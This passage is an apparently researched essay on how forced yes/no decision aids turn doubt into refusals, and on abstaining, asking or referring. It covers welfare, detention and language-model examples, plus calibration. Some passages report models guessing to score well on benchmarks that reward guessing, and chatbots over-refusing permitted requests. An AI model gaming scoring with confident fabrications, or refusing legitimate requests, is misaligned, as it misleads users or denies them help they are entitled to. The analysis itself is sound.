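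A provisional "no" can become final because the user defers to the screen. The designers may have intended "not eligible" to prompt the caseworker to look more closely, but if she confirms it without doing so, nobody examines the doubtful case.

### What forced answers conceal

People also have doubts that a forced choice hides. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first study, 60 participants had to choose a patient in each of 15 questions, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

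Participants who could flip a coin did so in 275 of 930 answers (about 30%), chose the more popular patient in 581, and chose the less popular one in 74. Participants who had to choose picked the more popular patient 751 times and the less popular one 149 times.

Undecided people did not choose at random when forced to pick a patient. When people had to choose, 83% of the votes went to the more popular patient. When they could flip a coin instead, that patient's share was 77% if the coin flips are divided equally between the patients, and 89% if they are ignored. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the undecided answers went to the more popular patient when the coin was unavailable. The undecided participants leaned one way but not strongly enough to want to decide, and the forced answers recorded this as an ordinary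 preference.

McElfresh and colleagues give an example in which two patients need the same kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the patient who drank less, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. The forced answers make one extra drink a week look like a strong reason to deny someone a kidney, although most people did not want it to decide who got one.

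In a larger study, two groups of 132 participants each judged 40 pairs of patients. The researchers tested several explanations of indecision, and none fitted everyone. Some participants flipped a coin when the patients seemed nearly equal, but others did so when both seemed highly deserving. For a few, the best explanation was that they avoided choosing when the patients seemed very different. So a coin flip alone does not show why someone was unsure.

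These studies concern moral preferences in imaginary cases, whereas the rules of a benefit usually determine a right answer. But they suggest a problem with building an aid from past decisions. If caseworkers could record only "approve" or "refuse", their records do not distinguish the refusals they were sure of from those they made because they had to choose something. A model trained on those records learns from both as examples of ineligible people.

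### Fingerprint checks for food rations in India

In the Indian state of Jharkhand, poor households collect subsidised grain from local ration shops. The state made most of them confirm their identity with a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop compares with the record for their Aadhaar number, India's national identity number. According to *Aadhaar, biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand*, a blog post by the research institute r.i.c.e., the check works only if several unreliable technologies function at the same time. If one fails, the household may leave without grain.

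The economist Jean Drèze told Scroll.in that some people had no Aadhaar number, and that for others the link between the number and the ration card was faulty. Others had fingerprints that the machine could not match, or got a message showing "zero quantity". None of these failures shows that a household is not entitled to food. A shop operator told The Wire that he saw several failures every month, especially among older villagers, who had walked miles through the forest to reach him. He cleaned their hands and tried each finger, but some still went home without their grain.

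A failed match is weak evidence of fraud if nearly everyone who comes to the shop is genuine. Suppose 990 of 1,000 visitors are genuine, and the machine rejects all ten impostors but also 3% of the genuine visitors. It then rejects about 30 people who are entitled to grain, so three out of four rejections are wrong, even though the machine is right about 97% of visitors.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) studied the stricter identity rules with a large randomised experiment and a natural experiment. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The paper attributes the harm mainly to how the state managed the transition.

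The fingerprint check did not cause all of this harm. In a reply published by Ideas for India, the same researchers report that the check alone did not reduce leakage, meaning grain that fails to reach its intended recipients. It increased exclusion by 2.4%, mostly among households that had not linked their ration cards to an Aadhaar number when the reform began. This is the study's clearest sign of a default refusal, because those households were missing a link in a database. Corruption fell with a separate, short-lived measure called reconciliation. Drèze and his co-authors, also writing for Ideas for India, called the researchers' summary of the findings misleading. They argue that this brief episode does little to change their view that the reforms brought pain without gain.

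The state also cancelled ration cards between 2016 and 2018, claiming they belonged to "ghost" beneficiaries. The Wire reports a sample survey that found close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. If the state had known this figure and nothing else, the threshold formula would have justified cancelling all the cards only if giving rations to a ghost was more than seven times as bad as cutting off a real family. Nobody seems to have asked for that judgement before the cancellations.

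### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2013 to help officers decide whether to detain immigrants. Koulish and Evans, in *Punishing with impunity*, explain that it was meant to curb detention by basing it on danger and flight risk. According to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, an officer asks a newly detained person dozens of questions, which can take 30 minutes or more, and the program makes a recommendation that the officer can accept or override.

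In 2017, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. The Department of Homeland Security wanted the tool to follow an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", according to its statement in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The Intercept (2020) reports that, according to government records, the tool had already stopped recommending bond in 2015. After the 2017 change, it could recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. An officer who wanted to release someone had to override the recommendation manually, according to the NYCLU, the civil liberties group that sued for the records.

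If release counts as the "yes", the designers here ruled it out at any probability instead of just raising the threshold, so even someone the program rated as low-risk could get "detain". The officer still spent half an hour collecting answers, which might suggest to both the officer and the detained person that the recommendation depended on the answers.

Few people seem to have benefited from officers' power to override a recommendation. According to groups that sued over detentions in New York in March 2020, ICE had released 47% of low-risk people between 2013 and June 2017 but only 4% afterwards. Daily Kos, a partisan news site, reported these figures. The change to the program cannot explain the whole fall. In the ACLU's *NYCLU Lawsuit*, a statement announcing the case, the plaintiffs' side accuses the New York office of adopting a secret policy against release. Officers may have followed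 the screen, the policy or both, but their power to override did not stop a recommendation from becoming the outcome for nearly everyone.

### When a system guesses instead

A forced choice can favour guessing over refusal. In many of the tests that developers use to compare language models, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such tests teach models to guess. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this scoring a guess earns more on average than "I don't know".

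Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer, deducts L points for a wrong one, and gives none for abstaining. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) × L points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above L / (1 + L). This is the threshold for the grant with L in place of a/b. If wrong answers lose no points, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer. If they lose four points, it should answer only when p is above 0.8. In the benefits office, the system answers "not eligible" when in doubt instead of "I don't know", so people reading the answer don't see that the system was unsure.

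Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions a fair answer with invented details could still score higher than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the effect on two of the company's models with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
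|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

Ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

The tests explain only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues also show mathematically why language models make such errors even before anyone tests them. In its initial training, a model learns patterns such as spelling from repeated examples, but no pattern lets it work out an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to make up at least 20% of birthdays at this stage. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but they argue that developers have little reason to choose a more cautious model if it scores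 worse on widely followed tests.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can decide whether to guess. They tried this on four models from 2025, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a simple check to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. The table gives the average score per question with and without this check.

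| Model | Usual scoring, without check | Usual scoring, with check | One-point penalty stated, without check | One-point penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for every model, but it lowered every score under the usual rules, so a developer trying to top the ranking would leave it out. When the rules stated a penalty for wrong answers, the check raised every score. Telling the models about the penalty was not enough, because when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

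This experiment shows that the scoring rule changes which method looks better, but not how a model would behave if developers trained it under a different rule. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on that from models rewarded for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, stating a penalty also makes a test less like ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. The mother who asks whether she qualifies for food assistance is unlikely to add that she could lose a month's groceries if the answer is a wrong "no".

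### Chatbots trained to comply or refuse

Chatbot developers have also used a forced choice to deal with dangerous requests. Here, refusing means declining to help, and the doubt is about whether the user intends harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models to treat each request as either safe or unsafe, answering safe requests fully and refusing unsafe ones outright.

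Small differences in wording could change the results. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. For subjects such as biology, where the same information can serve research or an attack, the rule writers faced the same choice as the grant agency. They could refuse many harmless users or risk helping a few dangerous ones.

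OpenAI used an alternative called safe completion for GPT-5 in 2025. The model can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline with a reason and a safer suggestion. During training, each reply gets one score between 0 and 1 for how well it follows the safety rules and another for how helpful it is. The reward is the product of the two. A detailed but clearly dangerous reply might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while safe general advice might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. With these scores, the model gets little reward for refusing without explanation.

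Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. In a comparison where only the safety training differed, safe completion made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same for other requests. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, judged the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older model's in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the new model's replies and 87% of the older model's as safe.

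All of these results come from the company that developed the method. The automatic grading also favours the method somewhat, because a bare refusal gets the lowest mark for helpfulness and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one. This may explain part of the largest gain, which came on malicious requests. The human comparison is better evidence, since the reviewers used their own judgement.

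Safe completion addresses doubt about the user, but not directly doubt about the facts. A chatbot that wrongly tells the mother she is ineligible breaks none of the rules in these tests, which covered matters such as crime, hate speech and private data. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later attempt to improve on bare refusals, describes a method that still refuses the requests a model would have refused before, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

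## Adding a third answer: abstain, ask or refer

OpenAI's safe-completion method gave a chatbot more options than complying or refusing. Similarly, a decision aid that is unsure about an applicant can abstain, ask for a missing fact, or refer the case to a person instead of answering yes or no.

Whether an aid should abstain, ask or refer depends on the reason for the doubt. If the mother left the rent box empty, asking her about it may settle the claim. If her file holds payslips from a job and a letter saying that she has lost that job, someone has to weigh the conflicting evidence. An aid that only abstains avoids giving the caseworker a misleading verdict but doesn't suggest what to do next.

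A probability near 0.5 doesn't show why a model is uncertain. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2017), in *Binary classification models with "Uncertain" predictions*, point out that the case may be unlike anything the model learned from, or the evidence may be evenly balanced. They compare these to a person answering "don't know" and "50:50", but propose the single label "Uncertain" for both. That may be enough for the experts in their examples, an oncologist who can order more tests and a toxicologist who can send a compound to the laboratory, but a new caseworker needs more guidance. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, criticise clinical chatbots that can only decide or abstain, because abstaining then covers both patients whose cases more information could settle and patients who need a clinician to take over.

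### When a referral is worth its cost

Chow's rule (1970) is to abstain when every available answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two answers whose errors are equally bad. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the aid answers yes when p, the probability that yes is correct, is above 1 − c, answers no when p is below c, and abstains in between. With c = 0.2, it answers only if p is above 0.8 or below 0.2. If c is 0.5 or more, abstaining never lowers the expected loss, because the more probable answer is wrong at most half the time.

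For the grant agency, a wrongful grant costs 4 points and a wrongful refusal costs 1. Suppose that a referral costs 0.3, for the reviewer's time and the applicant's wait, and always leads to the correct decision. A refusal costs p on average, so a referral is cheaper when p is above 0.3. A grant costs 4 × (1 − p) on average, so a referral is cheaper when

4 × (1 − p) > 0.3, which means p < 0.925

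The aid should therefore refer applicants whose probability of being eligible lies between 0.3 and 0.925.

| Group | Probability of being eligible | Average cost of a grant | Average cost of a refusal | Cost of a referral | Cheapest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.3 | Grant |
| Doubtful | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Refer |
| Weak | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Refuse |

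With only two answers, the aid refused the 300 doubtful applicants. Now it refers them, and the number of eligible people refused falls from 200 to 20. The total penalty falls from 300 points to 210, made up of 100 for wrongful grants, 20 for wrongful refusals and 90 for referrals. The agency still pays 25 ineligible people because they are in the strong group, which nobody reviews.

The aid should never refer anyone if a referral loses more than 0.8 points. At the old threshold of 0.8, a grant and a refusal both lose 0.8 points on average, and at any other probability the better of the two loses less. For the doubtful group, referral stops being worthwhile when it loses 0.6 points.

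The cost of referral can also vary from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). An agency that raises this cost for some families may also need to raise the cost of wrongly refusing them. For example, waiting is harder for a family without savings, so the agency might set the cost of referring such a family at 0.7. If it changes nothing else, the aid will refuse the family at once when p is 0.6, which spares the family the wait. But a wrongful refusal also does more harm to this family. If the agency counts that harm as 2 points instead of 1, the average cost of refusal rises to 1.2 and the aid refers the family instead.

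The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. An agency therefore has to check how far off its aid's probabilities are before relying on limits such as 0.3 and 0.925.

### Coverage and error rate

Coverage is the share of cases the aid answers. When the grant aid refers the doubtful group, its coverage falls from 100% to 70%. Its error rate on the cases it answers falls from 22.5% to 6.4%, because it makes 45 errors in 700 answers instead of 225 in 1,000.

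An error rate means little without the coverage, because an aid can look accurate by answering only the easiest cases. If the grant aid referred the weak group too, its error rate would fall to 5%, but its total penalty would rise from 210 points to 250. The extra 200 referrals would add 60 points and prevent only 20 wrongful refusals. If it referred everyone, it would make no errors, but its penalty would be 300 points, the same as for the aid that could only answer yes or no.

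A buyer should also ask whether a seller's error rate is a share of all cases or only of the cases the aid decided. Yang and Wu report accuracy among the cases a model decides, but they also count wrong decisions as a share of all cases. By that second measure, the same grant aid has an error rate of 4.5%.

Krstajic and colleagues measured the trade-off on real data. One of their models predicted whether each of 4,335 chemicals causes mutations, and it was wrong about 19.2% of them. When they labelled probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51 "Uncertain", the model left 2.1% of the chemicals undecided and its error rate on the rest fell to 18.6%. Wider bands reduced the error rate further in all three of their datasets. The benefit was less clear when they moved the threshold to 0.3 or 0.7, as an agency would if it considered one type of error worse than the other. No band around those thresholds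 improved both the share of actual positives and the share of actual negatives that the model classified correctly.

A band around the threshold can also miss verdicts that change when the model is retrained. Krstajic and colleagues retrained a model many times, leaving out one training example each time. The main model gave the drug memantine a probability of 0.7 of having a certain side effect in cells. The retrained models gave it probabilities from 0.42 to 0.75, so some of them reversed the verdict. The main model gave another drug, indoramin, a probability of 0.6, which is closer to the threshold of 0.5, yet every retrained model stayed above 0.5. A narrow band would have marked neither drug as uncertain.

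### Referrals that nobody decides

The saving in the grant example depends on someone deciding the referred cases. At 40 minutes a file, 300 referrals take 200 hours, and applicants whose files stay in the queue go without a grant, just as if they had been refused.

| What happens to the 300 referrals | Eligible people who get no grant | Ineligible people paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide all of them | 20 | 25 | 210 |
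| Reviewers decide half, and the rest lapse | 110 | 25 | 255 |
| All of them lapse | 200 | 25 | 300 |

If all the referrals lapse, 200 eligible people are turned away, as before. The aid's own records would show 300 referrals and only 20 wrongful refusals whether or not anyone had opened the files, so the agency has to record how each referral ends and how long it takes.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they wrongly refuse 20% of the eligible people in the doubtful group and wrongly pay 10% of the ineligible ones. These errors add an average of 0.28 points to the loss from each referral, bringing it to 0.58. Refusing everyone in the group gives an average loss of 0.6 points, so the reviews are only slightly better.

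### Learning to defer

Chow's rule, as the grant agency used it, treats every referral as equally useful. In learning to defer, developers instead train the referral rule on data about both the model and the people who would take over. The aid refers a case when a person is likely to do sufficiently better, so the cases it refers may not be the ones it is least sure about.

Suppose an office has 200 difficult cases and time to review 100 of them.

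| Type of case | Number | Share the aid gets right | Share the caseworker gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 100 | 70% | 55% |
| Family circumstances | 100 | 75% | 95% |

A rule based only on the aid's confidence would refer the irregular-income cases to the caseworker, because the aid is less accurate on them. But the caseworker is even less accurate on these cases, so the office would get 130 cases right, compared with 145 if the aid decided everything. If the aid referred the cases about family circumstances instead, the office would get 165 right.

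*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests such a rule on pictures that people had labelled. The researchers combined the labels into three simulated experts and added errors. They compared the rule with a system that relied on the model when its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise picked an expert at random. The learned rule was more accurate and had a lower overall cost, partly because it sent pictures to the experts better suited to them. But a random choice of expert is easy to beat, and the simulated experts never got tired or had a queue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) does consider experts whose performance changes, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts with too many cases.

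A benefits office would struggle to train a rule like this. It would need past cases that include the aid's answer, the caseworker's answer and the correct one, and the correct answer is often missing for wrongful refusals. The data would also go out of date if new caseworkers improve over their first year.

Another problem with estimating in advance how well people will do is that researchers often collect people's unaided decisions and assume they would decide the same way after an aid abstains. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician considered nine cases based on real patients and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination.

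Clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. Another 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. About 11% of the hidden predictions were actually correct, because no real system would identify errors perfectly. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions, and abstention recovered part of that loss.

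However, clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained failed to treat significantly more patients who needed treatment than clinicians working without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. The clinicians had all ticked a box confirming that the withheld prediction could be either positive or negative, so they probably did not misunderstand the message. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A working system cannot do this, so it might recover less accuracy.

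If caseworkers respond the same way, some referrals will end as default refusals even in a fully staffed office. This is only a possibility, because the study concerned medical treatment. An office could check by comparing how often reviewers approve similar applicants with and without a notice that the aid has abstained.

### Asking for the missing fact

An aid can settle a case without a reviewer by asking the user a relevant question. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes an aid that derives its questions from legal rules. It helps law enforcement staff check whether European law allows them to process or share personal data. The user describes the situation on a form, and the system tests which legal rules apply and whether the situation satisfies them.

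One of these rules allows the processing of sensitive data, such as health records, only if it is strictly necessary and there are safeguards for the person's rights. In addition, the law must authorise the processing, or the processing must protect someone's vital interests, or the person must have made the data public. If the situation satisfies one or more rules and they agree, the system gives a verdict and cites the law. If rules apply but the situation satisfies none of them, the system treats the case as undecided and looks for facts that could settle it.

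In the simplest version, the system checks each rule's conditions in order and stops at the first one the form does not satisfy. It then ranks the rules by how far it got and asks about the missing conditions. This can waste the user's time, because an officer who confirms that the processing is necessary might then have to answer a second question, about legal authorisation. The ranking can also mislead, because a rule that fails on one early condition ranks below a rule that fails on three late ones.

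Bouche-Pillon and colleagues therefore propose a second version. When the system finds an unmet condition, it notes the condition, removes it from the rule and continues checking. It also removes any later conditions that make sense only if the first one holds. For example, if nothing shows that the user belongs to a law enforcement agency, the system does not need to check whether that agency has jurisdiction. The system can then ask the user for all the missing information at once. If the user cannot answer, or the answers do not help, the case stays "undecided".

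An aid for food assistance could work similarly. It would detect that the mother's rent is missing and ask her for it instead of counting it as zero, and it would ask about childcare costs at the same time.

If two rules apply to a situation but contradict each other, the system shows both and asks the user which should prevail. It adopts the answer temporarily and sends it to an expert for validation. This may suit the qualified staff the researchers designed it for, but a new caseworker could not answer that question, so an aid for her should send the case straight to the expert.

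The design can still produce default refusals. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues add an implied rule that processing sensitive data is forbidden unless an exception applies. By their logic, a form with no information about necessity would satisfy this rule, so the system would answer "prohibited" before asking for that information. An office that copies the design should make the aid ask about a missing exception before it applies the default. The researchers have so far tested the system only as a proof of concept, which leaves open whether users understand its questions.

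Chatbots have no list of conditions to work through and must judge whether information is missing. Yang and Wu tested this with three models from 2026 and 50 synthetic patients, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence about each patient. In each of the 200 resulting situations, the models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. They were not told how much evidence remained hidden. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the situations.

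The models differed widely even when they had all the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half of these cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT 5.6 Terra. An office that replaces one model with another could therefore change how many applicants get a question instead of a decision, without changing any rule.

Asking also helped less than one might expect. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving a fact it had chosen and 57% of the time after receiving a random one. This difference was statistically uncertain, and the chosen facts did not reliably increase the share of correct diagnoses. Compared with a version of Qwen that could only decide or abstain, the version that could also ask avoided some wrong diagnoses but lost some correct ones.

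### How users react to abstention

*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) found no sign that users think less of an aid that admits it cannot answer, though designers may worry that they will. Participants decided whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with the help of a simulated aid. Most phrases were clear, but ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". The aid gave one group correct suggestions on the ambiguous phrases, gave another wrong ones, and abstained for the third.

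Among the 108 participants with valid responses, those given correct suggestions labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly, those whose aid abstained labelled 69% correctly, and those given wrong suggestions 42%. The groups did not differ significantly in how competent or trustworthy they found the aid. More than half of the people given wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them. If people respond the same way whatever the mix of right and wrong suggestions, these figures imply that an aid should suggest an answer to an ambiguous phrase only if it is right about such phrases more than 79% of the time.

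Abstention can also change what people do with later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group always received advice. The other learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. For this group, the AI showed "No advice available" on two randomly selected decisions. The researchers measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions, when both groups received it.

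| How participants rated their own financial skill | Accepted advice when the AI always advised | Accepted advice when the AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to accept advice than they would otherwise have been, and its effect on them differed significantly from its effect on the other participants. Acceptance fell among the others, but the fall was too small to rule out chance. For the self-rated experts, abstention seems mainly to have prevented a decline. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those whose AI abstained went from 61% to 67%.

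Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since the self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that the lower effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15. They also asked about effort only after the decisions, so they cannot establish that effort fell before acceptance rose.

The results don't mean that an office should prevent its aid from abstaining when novices use it. All the advice in the experiment was correct, so accepting less of it could only make decisions worse. When an aid makes mistakes, accepting less of its advice might protect people. The abstentions in the experiment were also random, whereas a useful aid would abstain on the cases it is likely to get wrong.

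People who want an answer may dislike abstention more than people who want help with a decision. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions on subjects such as health and law, with prepared responses. Some responses were correct, some were false, and for most participants two or four were abstentions, which the paper calls refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but they were still more satisfied with the false answers than with the abstentions.

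Explaining abstentions helped when they were rare. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction with an abstention rose from 1.23 to 1.91 when the AI added that it had found too little or conflicting information. When the AI abstained on four questions instead of two, the same reasons raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a statistically significant difference. Participants also did not consider an abstaining AI's answers more accurate.

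Papenmeier's participants could label the phrases themselves when the aid abstained, whereas Nahar's rated responses to questions the researchers had chosen, and an abstention left the question unanswered. The mother at home with a chatbot would also be left without an answer to a question that matters to her. If she rates the chatbot's replies, she may rate a wrong "you don't qualify" higher than "I don't know", and a developer who trains the chatbot on such ratings would teach it to guess. But Nahar and colleagues measured only satisfaction and other opinions. Their participants also lost nothing by receiving a false answer, and someone who had missed a month of benefits because of one might rate it differently.

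### Unequal, abusive and excessive abstention

An aid can abstain far more often for some groups than for others. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 grant applicants are self-employed, and their irregular incomes put 150 of them in the doubtful group. The remaining 150 doubtful cases come from the other 750 applicants. The aid then refers 60% of the self-employed and 20% of everyone else. Even if reviewers decide every case correctly, the self-employed are more likely to have to wait for their money. If the referrals lapse, 36% of all self-employed applicants are eligible but lose the grant as a result, compared with 12% of the others.

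The agency would not notice this from the overall coverage, so it should calculate coverage, waiting time and final decisions for each group. Fixing the problem is harder than detecting it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that sets separate limits on how often a model abstains on positive and negative cases, and the agency could try similar limits for groups of applicants. But a limit alone would force the aid to guess about more self-employed people. Better information about irregular incomes, or more reviewers who understand them, would address the cause.

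An office can also use abstention as a pretext for not helping people. If it wants to spend less without refusing more applicants, it can have the aid refer more cases and leave the queue understaffed. An applicant whose case is "under review" may have no decision to appeal, and the office's refusal rate looks low. The option to refer also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it in the affected person's favour. The detention program that could no longer recommend release could still refer cases to a supervisor, but ICE still released few low-risk people.

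An outsider can detect such a pretext only if the office records why the aid referred each case, who took it over and when they decided it. A deadline helps if missing it has consequences for the office. If overdue applications to the grant agency were automatically refused, the agency would save money by leaving them in the queue. If they were provisionally approved, leaving all 300 unopened would mean paying 120 ineligible people, which would give the agency a strong reason to hire reviewers. The agency might reject this rule where it could not recover the money, but it could at least pay applicants part of the grant while they wait.

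Some aids abstain too often even without such a motive. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, had the lowest rate of invented answers on the questions it attempted but declined 57% of the questions that had an answer. Other aids still abstain too rarely. Yang and Wu cite research in which medical chatbots often committed to a diagnosis even though they could have abstained. Before introducing a third answer, an office should therefore test the aid on both incomplete files and complete files with a known outcome, and count the questions and referrals that no caseworker would have needed.

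## Checking that a confidence figure can be trusted

A confidence figure beside a verdict, like the probabilities the grant agency uses for referral, is useful only if it is accurate. An office can check the figure against past cases where it knows the right answer.

### Counting how often the aid was right

The office groups the aid's past outputs by stated confidence, then compares the share of each group that was right with that confidence. Suppose the aid gave 200 verdicts with 90% confidence. About 180 of them should be right. If the office finds that only 150 were, the aid was right 75% of the time and was overconfident by 15 points.

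With 200 cases, the margin of error around 75% is about six points either way, so chance does not explain the gap. With 20 cases, the margin would be about 19 points, too wide for a useful estimate of how far off the confidence figure is.

The average can hide a group that the aid serves badly. Suppose half of the 200 verdicts concerned employees and half concerned self-employed people.

| Applicants | Verdicts marked 90% | Right | True rate |
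|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Self-employed | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The figure is accurate for employees and 30 points too high for the self-employed. If the office changed it to 75% for everyone, it would appear perfectly calibrated in an overall check, but it would be 15 points too low for employees and 15 points too high for the self-employed. The office therefore has to repeat the count for each group it is worried about, with enough cases in each.

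The office also needs a reliable record of the right answers. If it counts a verdict as right because a caseworker confirmed it, automation bias will make the aid look accurate. Appeals are not a reliable record either, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. A better method is to have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases afresh, without seeing the aid's verdicts.

### Expected calibration error

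Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gaps in one number. For each group, the analyst takes the difference between the average stated confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its direction, and then averages these differences weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = sum of (outputs in group / all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented aid with 1,000 outputs.

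| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 310 | 62% | 2 |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.5 points, but the gap is widest, at 15 points, where the caseworker has most reason to accept the verdict. The ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the outputs, a weakness that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out. If the analyst put all 1,000 outputs in one group, errors in opposite directions would partly cancel and the ECE would be 3.5 points.

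An aid can reach an ECE of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every case. The Brier score shows the difference between this and confidence figures that vary usefully by case. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For the 200 verdicts above, stating 90% for everyone scores 0.21, stating 75% for everyone scores 0.1875, and stating 90% for employees and 60% for the self-employed scores 0.165. The second and third methods both have an ECE of zero, but only the third helps the caseworker decide which files to open.

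Buyers who compare two aids by ECE can also mistake accuracy for good calibration. If both attach 95% to every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their ECEs are 5 and 25 points, even though neither aid's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for accuracy, for instance by comparing two language models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. The model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse. ECE still shows whether the displayed number is true on average, but an office that wants to refer doubtful cases also needs to know whether confidence drops when the aid is wrong.

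### Correcting the figures

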